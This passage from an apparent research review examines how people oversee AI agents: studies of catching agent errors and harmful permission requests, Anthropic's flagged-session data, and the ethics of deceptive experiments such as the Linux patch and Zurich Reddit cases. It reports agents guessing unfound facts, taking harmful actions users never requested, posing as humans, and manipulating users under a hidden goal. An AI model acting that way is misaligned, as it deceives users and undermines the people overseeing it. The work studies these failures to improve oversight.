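In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

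In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. Besides the flowchart and the short text linked to screenshots, the researchers tested a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught the most wrong answers with the list, 65%, but also took the longest, about nine minutes per answer. As with the other two displays, the difference may come from the tasks.

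The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new people. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and four using the same record with the requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence added. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
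| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports accuracy as percentages, but the counts can be worked out from its averages. Those counts show that the new display did not raise the catch rate, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false refusals. People who missed an error also became more confident that the agent was right.

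The gain in speed is less certain than the paper's summary suggests, because the 95% confidence interval for the time difference includes zero. The interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if several answers from one person came from different people. The study is therefore better evidence that a clearer display may fail to improve review than of the exact size of any effect.

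These studies used real mistakes, which made them more realistic in one respect, but half of the answers in the third study were wrong, probably far more than most users would tolerate. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so the catch rate of 13 in 24 may well be higher than in real work.

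Real mistakes are also harder to score than planted errors. The aquarium charged different prices on different days and offered a discount to local residents, so the right answer depended on what the user wanted. In the second study, the researchers realised partway through that "insufficient information" was a valid answer to some of the questions. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity, but researchers may choose ones that are unusually easy or hard to notice.

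### Knowing that someone is watching

The mammogram study is the clearest comparison of observed and ordinary work. Radiologists missed far fewer inserted cancers in the laboratory than in their normal work, but cancers were also far more common in the laboratory, so being observed may not be why they missed fewer.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Not knowing should have limited any special effort to catch dangerous commands, but it could also have encouraged them to finish the coding task quickly. Being observed would normally raise the catch rate, while the lack of consequences would lower it. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the 13.6% catch rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit for developers at work.

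### Oversight before the prompt appears

Experiments on permission prompts usually begin when the request appears. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had often done much of their oversight by then. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or kept a file of standing instructions. Many drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves.

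A reviewer who helped plan the agent's task knows what the agent should be doing and may spot a request that doesn't belong, but may also trust a request because it seems to follow from the plan. An experiment in which participants take over a stranger's half-finished project cannot show either effect. Researchers could have half the participants plan the task with the agent, give the other half a finished plan, and compare how well each group catches the same harmful requests.

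Experiments also often rule out the shortcuts that developers use when they review finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct
- skimming the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject is unfamiliar

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Shortcuts such as comparing agents or running a test suite save time, but each fails in a predictable way. For example, a test suite will not show that the agent sent a file to an outside address. A realistic study would let participants use these shortcuts and would include some errors that each one would miss.

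The interviews are a better guide to which activities exist than to how common they are, because the participants were heavy users who mainly gave their agents small tasks. The participants rarely watched an agent work, whereas 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. The samples differ, and "watching" could mean anything from occasional glances to close attention. Screen recordings would help show how much developers actually monitor their agents.

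### Harm in flagged sessions

Production logs record real work instead of artificial tasks. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that a model rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity of harm, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with automatic screening.

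This establishes that serious unrequested harm got past manual approval in real use. It is much weaker evidence that automatic screening prevents more harm, because users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, which would have led to more harm under either system. But automatically screened sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which would bias the comparison against automatic screening.

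The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so automatic screening could have the lower percentage and still have a larger number of sessions with serious harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode. If Anthropic flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, 63 would contain serious harm. If it flagged 3,000 of the automatic ones, perhaps because a blocked action triggers a flag, 72 would. Automatic screening would have the larger number whenever its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

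Random grading errors would affect both modes and tend to make the difference between them look smaller. The more serious risk is that the screening system and the grader miss the same kinds of harm because both are AI models. This would make automatic screening look safer than it is. Human experts could check for this by grading a random sample without knowing which mode the user had chosen.

Finally, many users let some commands run without a prompt even in "manual" sessions, so a person did not necessarily read and approve each harmful action. To study reviewers, researchers would need to know whether each harmful action triggered a prompt and how quickly the user answered it.

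Code review logs have similar problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review could produce such a gap even if reviewers treated AI-assisted code like any other.

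Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that took place. When people took part, they were often giving instructions to an agent. Counting every human comment as oversight would therefore overestimate how much checking people did.

### Four routes to realism

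| Route | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated workday | Random assignment and known errors | Real consequences and the fatigue of a full day |
| Planted errors in live work | Real tasks, colleagues and deadlines | Full control over the surrounding work, and errors too dangerous to imitate |
| Staggered rollout | Real work over months or years | A known right answer for each decision |
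| Multi-week diary | Daily changes in mood, workload and trust | Errors that the reviewer never noticed |

A simulated workday puts many kinds of request into one session, as Yan's study did with 18 actions. This works well for comparing interfaces because all participants can see the same requests. But a one-hour simulation cannot show how eight hours of work affect a reviewer.

Planting errors in live work comes closest to measuring a real catch rate, as airports and the radiology study have shown, but it raises difficult questions of consent and safety. It can also keep errors rare. Suppose 200 developers each answer 100 prompts a working day, and their company replaces the text of one prompt per developer each month with a harmful command that never runs. Harmful prompts would then make up about 0.05% of the total. After six months the company would have 1,200 decisions. If answers from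 the same person have a correlation of 0.3, that is enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about five percentage points.

In a staggered rollout, people receive a new tool or rule at different times, so those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose the share of requests that developers refuse rises from 3% to 5% among those who get a new approval prompt, and from 3% to 4% among those still using the old one. The new prompt's estimated effect is an increase of one percentage point, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

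He and colleagues used this method to study AI adoption at the company that aimed to double its output. Early adopters had already been producing far more pull requests than other developers, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer with their own past. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use.

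Developers still chose when to start, so some may have adopted AI just as their work was about to change for other reasons. A company testing a new approval prompt could avoid this by introducing it to teams in random order. It would also need to plant errors to know which approvals were mistakes.

Diaries can capture information that logs omit. Each evening for several weeks, developers could record how rushed and tired they felt, how closely they read the agent's requests, and any mistakes they discovered. Researchers could then compare each person's busy days with their quiet ones. However, developers can't report missed errors they never discover, so their diaries would make some days of poor reviewing look good. Answering the questions every day may also make developers read more carefully.

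A company can combine these routes by testing two prompt designs in the laboratory and in live work. If developers catch 70% of planted errors with design A and 80% with design B in the laboratory, but 40% and 50% at work, the laboratory catch rates are too high but still show which design is better. If the order reverses at work, the company should not use that laboratory task to choose between designs.

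## Consent, deception and harm

Researchers normally tell people what a study is about before asking them to take part. In a study of how people review agent actions, this can spoil the result. A developer who knows that four of the next 200 requests are harmful will look for them, so the study will measure the catch rate of an alert reviewer. Researchers therefore often withhold the study's purpose. Many also mislead participants by planting requests that show commands the agent never proposed.

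### The argument for deception

The usual defence of deceiving participants has four premises: the research needs the deception, the risk is low, no honest method would work as well, and the researchers explain everything soon afterwards.

Deception is most needed when researchers want to know how many harmful requests reviewers catch on an ordinary day. It is less needed when they compare two prompt designs, because both groups can be equally alert, although that alertness might hide a difference that appears only when reviewers are inattentive. Deceiving participants serves no purpose if the study is too small to answer its question.

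Any estimate of risk has to include people outside the study. For example, a developer who approves a planted upload of customer records risks little more than embarrassment if the upload never runs, but if it does run, the customers bear most of the harm.

Deception is often unnecessary, because people can consent to being tested without knowing when. The radiologists in the mammogram study had agreed to take part, yet none reported recognising an inserted case. Testing with consent takes longer, because participants need time to stop looking for the tests. People who decline may also review differently from those who accept.

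An explanation can repair the harm of a false belief, but it cannot restore wasted time, and researchers cannot give one to people they cannot identify.

### What the rules require

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, which normally requires informed consent. Beneficence means reducing possible harm and weighing it against the expected benefit. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers should not keep using one overworked group because it is convenient. The Menlo Report (2012) adapts these principles to computing research and asks researchers to consider everyone a study might affect, not only its subjects.

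The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, puts the Belmont principles into practice. It generally requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines a study's risks and consent procedure. An IRB can allow researchers to alter or omit parts of the consent information, and some low-risk studies are exempt from full review. Members of the American Psychological Association (APA) are also bound by its standard on deception.

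| Rule | When researchers may deceive | What they must tell participants |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, altered consent | The risk is minimal, the study is impracticable otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare do not suffer | Further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate |
| Common Rule, exemption | The study is brief and harmless, and participants agree in advance to the deception | Beforehand, that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purpose, or misled about it |
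| APA standard | The study has significant expected value, no effective honest method is feasible, and researchers expect no physical pain or severe distress | The deception, as early as feasible and no later than the end of data collection, with the right to withdraw their data |

Full consent should count as "impracticable" only if obtaining it would prevent the researchers from answering their question. It isn't enough that many people would refuse, since consent exists to let them refuse.

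The exemption fits the developer's two-hour session poorly. The regulation, as published by USAMRDC, the US Army's medical research command, requires the intervention to be brief and researchers to have no reason to expect that participants will find it embarrassing. Two hours may not count as brief, and a developer who learns that they approved a password leak may well be embarrassed. SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation from a federal advisory committee, explains that the exemption is for studies where an IRB would add little protection, because the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy. A hidden test inside someone's own project should therefore go to an IRB.

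Researchers can get participants' agreement in advance without revealing much about the study. UC Santa Barbara gives the example of a study that randomly assigns customers to one of two common tipping policies. The customers know that they are in a study and that the researchers will reveal some aspects of it only at the end. A consent form for developers could similarly say that some information about the session will be incomplete or false until it ends, without mentioning harmful commands.

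### Company studies outside the federal rules

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). It usually doesn't cover studies that a company runs with its own money on its employees, customers or hired testers, so it would not normally cover Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. A federal grant would bring such a study under the rule, and a university partner may require approval from its own IRB whoever pays. Data protection and employment law apply in any case.

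Companies can set up their own review boards. An internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics supervised the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The researchers required participants to pass a quiz on the debriefing. They thought causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they measured decisions with small stakes. This protects participants but leaves uncertain whether people would be as easy to sway when the stakes are higher.

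Many employers already deceive their staff by sending fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Readers of *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, disagreed about whether this is comparable to research without consent. One found such tests annoying but far less serious than medical experiments. Another replied that a senior manager will have authorised the tests and that employees have probably accepted terms of use that cover them. Authorisation and accepted terms make the tests legitimate for the employer, but accepting the terms is weak evidence of consent because few employees can refuse them.

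### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota secretly tested the maintainers of the Linux kernel. They used anonymous email addresses to submit three patches that each fixed a small bug but introduced a security flaw.

Wu and Lu (2020) described their precautions in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. Each patch changed fewer than five lines. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers pointed out its flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply it, and supplied a correct patch. They apologised for wasting maintainers' time but said they had found no better method.

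No ethics board reviewed the study beforehand. Wu and Lu said they had not thought of it as human research, because it examined the patching process instead of individuals and collected no personal information. They consulted their university's IRB only after people objected to the paper's abstract on Twitter, and the IRB agreed that it was not human-subject research. But the patching process consists largely of people reading patches, so its catch rate depends on their judgment. Even if the IRB applied the legal definition correctly, the maintainers did unpaid work for an experiment they had not agreed to join.

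*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter signed by Linderud, Torres-Arias and two others, warned that the study could damage trust between academics and open-source developers. It also pointed out that automated systems copy some changes into other versions of Linux, and might copy a flawed patch without its correction.

A leading security conference had accepted the paper, and four reviewers had rated it in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. After a fuller investigation in 2021, the conference's programme committee concluded that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail and had not debriefed participants. The committee also argued that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as valuable scientifically and much less dangerous (IEEE S&P, 2021).

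The radiology study suggests that simulated projects can't always replace live work, but the committee was right about the Linux study. Its deception produced almost no usable evidence about review. None of the flawed patches entered Linux, though not necessarily because maintainers noticed the planted flaws. Even if they had caught all three flaws, their true catch rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 29% to 100%.

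The researchers withdrew the paper and apologised. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then "be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches."

By then, a senior maintainer had banned the whole university from contributing after the same group sent a later batch of poor patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says the group sent these later patches in good faith. But the maintainers could no longer assume good faith, so they rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 of these were correct and 39 needed fixing. Because of three test patches, the community spent far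 more time on additional work than anyone had spent reading the patches themselves.

The conference set up an ethics committee that can reject papers regardless of their technical merit or IRB approval. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* quotes a professor with 20 years' experience of leading IRBs who thought that oversight of computer science experiments belonged within university departments rather than with IRBs.

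The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get explicit agreement from each developer in an experiment and to give them full disclosure. Taken literally, the guidelines rule out withholding information even from developers who agree to it, which makes them stricter than the Common Rule.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied people who post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. Over about four months, AI-controlled accounts posted 1,783 comments without disclosing that AI wrote them. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had a language model infer the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

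A university ethics committee reviewed this project in advance. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

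The researchers even falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent, and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The Decoder quotes these instructions in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers gave much the same defence as their counterparts in Minnesota. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They had also checked every comment for harm before posting it. The information scientist Casey Fiesler replied that deceiving and manipulating people without their consent is not "low risk". In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), another critic, Sara Gilbert, asked whether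 users would still trust that they were talking to people.

Checking comments one at a time could not have prevented that loss of trust, because even a polite and accurate AI comment can harm a forum whose members expect to be arguing with other people. The researchers could have tested persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, as OpenAI had done, without experimenting on users. They could also have approached the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who contacted them first. Neither option would have measured how secret AI comments affect users, but both could have shown a good deal about persuasion.

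The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important, but the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. According to SWI swissinfo.ch, a data protection official was also concerned that users appeared to have been profiled. The ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

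Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the Zurich study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they did not conclude that such experiments should stop. Zurich's committee saw the problems but had no power to act on them. Minnesota's IRB saw its own university's study too late and with too little detail. Researchers who plan to deceive reviewers need a committee that sees the full design before the study begins and can reject it.

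### Preventing real damage and distress

In the University of Minnesota study, the main safeguard against an approved flaw entering the Linux kernel was an email from the researchers. Software is a better safeguard if it blocks the planted action regardless of what the participant decides. The dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved were never run.

In live work, researchers also have to prevent damage from the reviewer's reaction to a test. A developer who approves a fake upload of customer records, then notices what they approved, might wake colleagues, replace every password or report a data breach. One who believes the agent deleted a folder might restore an old backup over newer files. The researchers should therefore have someone on call who can confirm within minutes that a request was a test.

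Repeated tests may also lead developers to assume that any alarming request is fake. If they then approve a real one out of curiosity, the study has caused the kind of accident it was meant to help prevent. Developers need a clear instruction to refuse every harmful request, including any that looks like a test.

Two hours of ordinary reviewing is probably no more stressful than an afternoon at work, but a whole day under a strict countdown could be. Participants should be able to stop at any point and be paid for the time they worked. The debriefing may also cause distress if a developer who felt competent learns that they approved all four harmful requests. Researchers can tell everyone that the session contained planted errors and give individual scores only to those who ask.

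The right to withdraw data can distort the results, because people who did badly have more reason to use it. Suppose 40 of 100 developers catch a planted error and 60 miss it. If ten of those who missed it withdraw their data, the catch rate among the remaining 90 is 44%. Researchers should respect the withdrawals and report how many there were. Readers can then work out that the rate for all 100 was between 40% and 50%.

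### Employees and their managers

Employees find it hard to refuse an invitation from their manager, even when the study is described as voluntary. Someone outside the chain of command should recruit participants, and managers should not learn who agreed. The study should take place in paid hours, and anyone who declines should have other work of equal standing.

Employees also need protection from how their employer might use their results. Airport managers already use planted threats to select screeners for retraining, and a software company might be tempted to use planted commands the same way. According to Long Island University's guidance, one route to exemption under the Common Rule requires that disclosing participants' responses would not damage their employability or reputation. Records naming the employees who approved a password leak would not meet this requirement.

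Punishing people for such results would also be unfair, because a handful of planted errors is a poor measure of one person's skill. Suppose a company has 200 developers who would each catch 75% of harmful requests in the long run. If each sees four planted errors, about 52 of them will catch two or fewer by chance, even though they are as skilled as the rest.

Researchers should keep the list that links names to results outside the company, and agree in writing before the study that managers will see only group figures. Group figures can still expose individuals. If a team of five has a catch rate of 0%, its manager knows that all five missed every error, so researchers should combine results from several teams.

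These protections require an employer to give up information it might want for good reasons, such as deciding who needs training. The employer can instead offer training to everyone, or run a separate assessment that employees know will count. Using a research study to assess employees as well would give participants a reason to behave unusually and make the next group less willing to join.

### Publishing what fools reviewers

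A study that finds which false descriptions get past reviewers helps people who design prompts, but it also helps anyone who wants to get a malicious command approved. The risk depends on how specific the results are. Knowing that reviewers become less careful after many prompts gives an attacker little help, but an attacker could immediately use the exact wording that persuaded 60% of developers to upload a password file.

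Withholding the materials makes a study harder to replicate. Busse and colleagues could repeat the pop-up experiment closely because they had the original software. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the catch rates and the general type of disguise, and share the exact requests only with researchers who agree to protect them. If the study reveals a weakness in a particular product, its maker should have time to fix it before publication.

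Publication can also reward bad conduct. Reddit's moderators feared that publishing the Zurich results would encourage more unauthorised experiments, while the researchers argued that the findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. Both points have merit, but a journal that accepts such a study gives other researchers reason to think they can break the rules and apologise later.

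### Whether debriefing undoes harm

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which effects of a deception remain after researchers explain it. In an online experiment, 488 people asked an AI agent for advice on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money or using AI for mental health support. The agent had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone towards risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the agent's manipulative tactics and explained its hidden motives, starting after the agent's third reply.

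Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true a statement related to the agent's goal was. Their ratings moved towards the goal by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. Smith and colleagues then told all participants that the agent had been manipulative, revealed its hidden goal, and asked them about AI assistants in general. A full debriefing followed. The table compares the answers about AI assistants, on a scale from 1 to 7, with those from before the conversation.

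| View of AI assistants in general | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every drop was statistically significant except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI, but everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent and was told about the manipulation. Being told could have lowered trust as much as the conversation did. Adding a group that talked to an honest agent would show how much of the change came from answering the same questions twice.

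Lower trust may leave participants better off if it makes them check AI advice before acting on it, or read an agent's requests more closely after a study. But a developer who stops believing accurate descriptions will refuse more harmless requests, and the researchers will have caused that harm. The study measured trust only within one session, so its results don't show how long these changes lasted.

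The debriefing only partly removed the influence of the agent's advice. Among people without DISARM, the intention to follow at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on the same scale. Among those with DISARM, it was already at 3.23 and fell to 2.81. A warning during the conversation may therefore protect people better than an explanation afterwards, although the experiment was not designed to compare the two. People may still have had good reason to follow some of the advice, since a manipulative agent can give some good advice.

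Participants did not rate the original statement again after learning of the manipulation, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift persisted. Researchers who deceive participants should measure the affected belief before the study, after the deception, after the debriefing, and again a few weeks later. The debriefing has failed if the belief has not returned to about where it started, compared with a group that was never deceived.

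For a study of permission prompts, a good debriefing would show developers each planted request, explain what was false about it, and confirm that it never ran. It should also tell them that most people miss some planted errors, if that is true. This would probably correct false beliefs about the project and ease some embarrassment. It would not help customers whose records had really leaked or colleagues who had spent a night responding to a false alarm, so researchers have to prevent those harms before the study starts.
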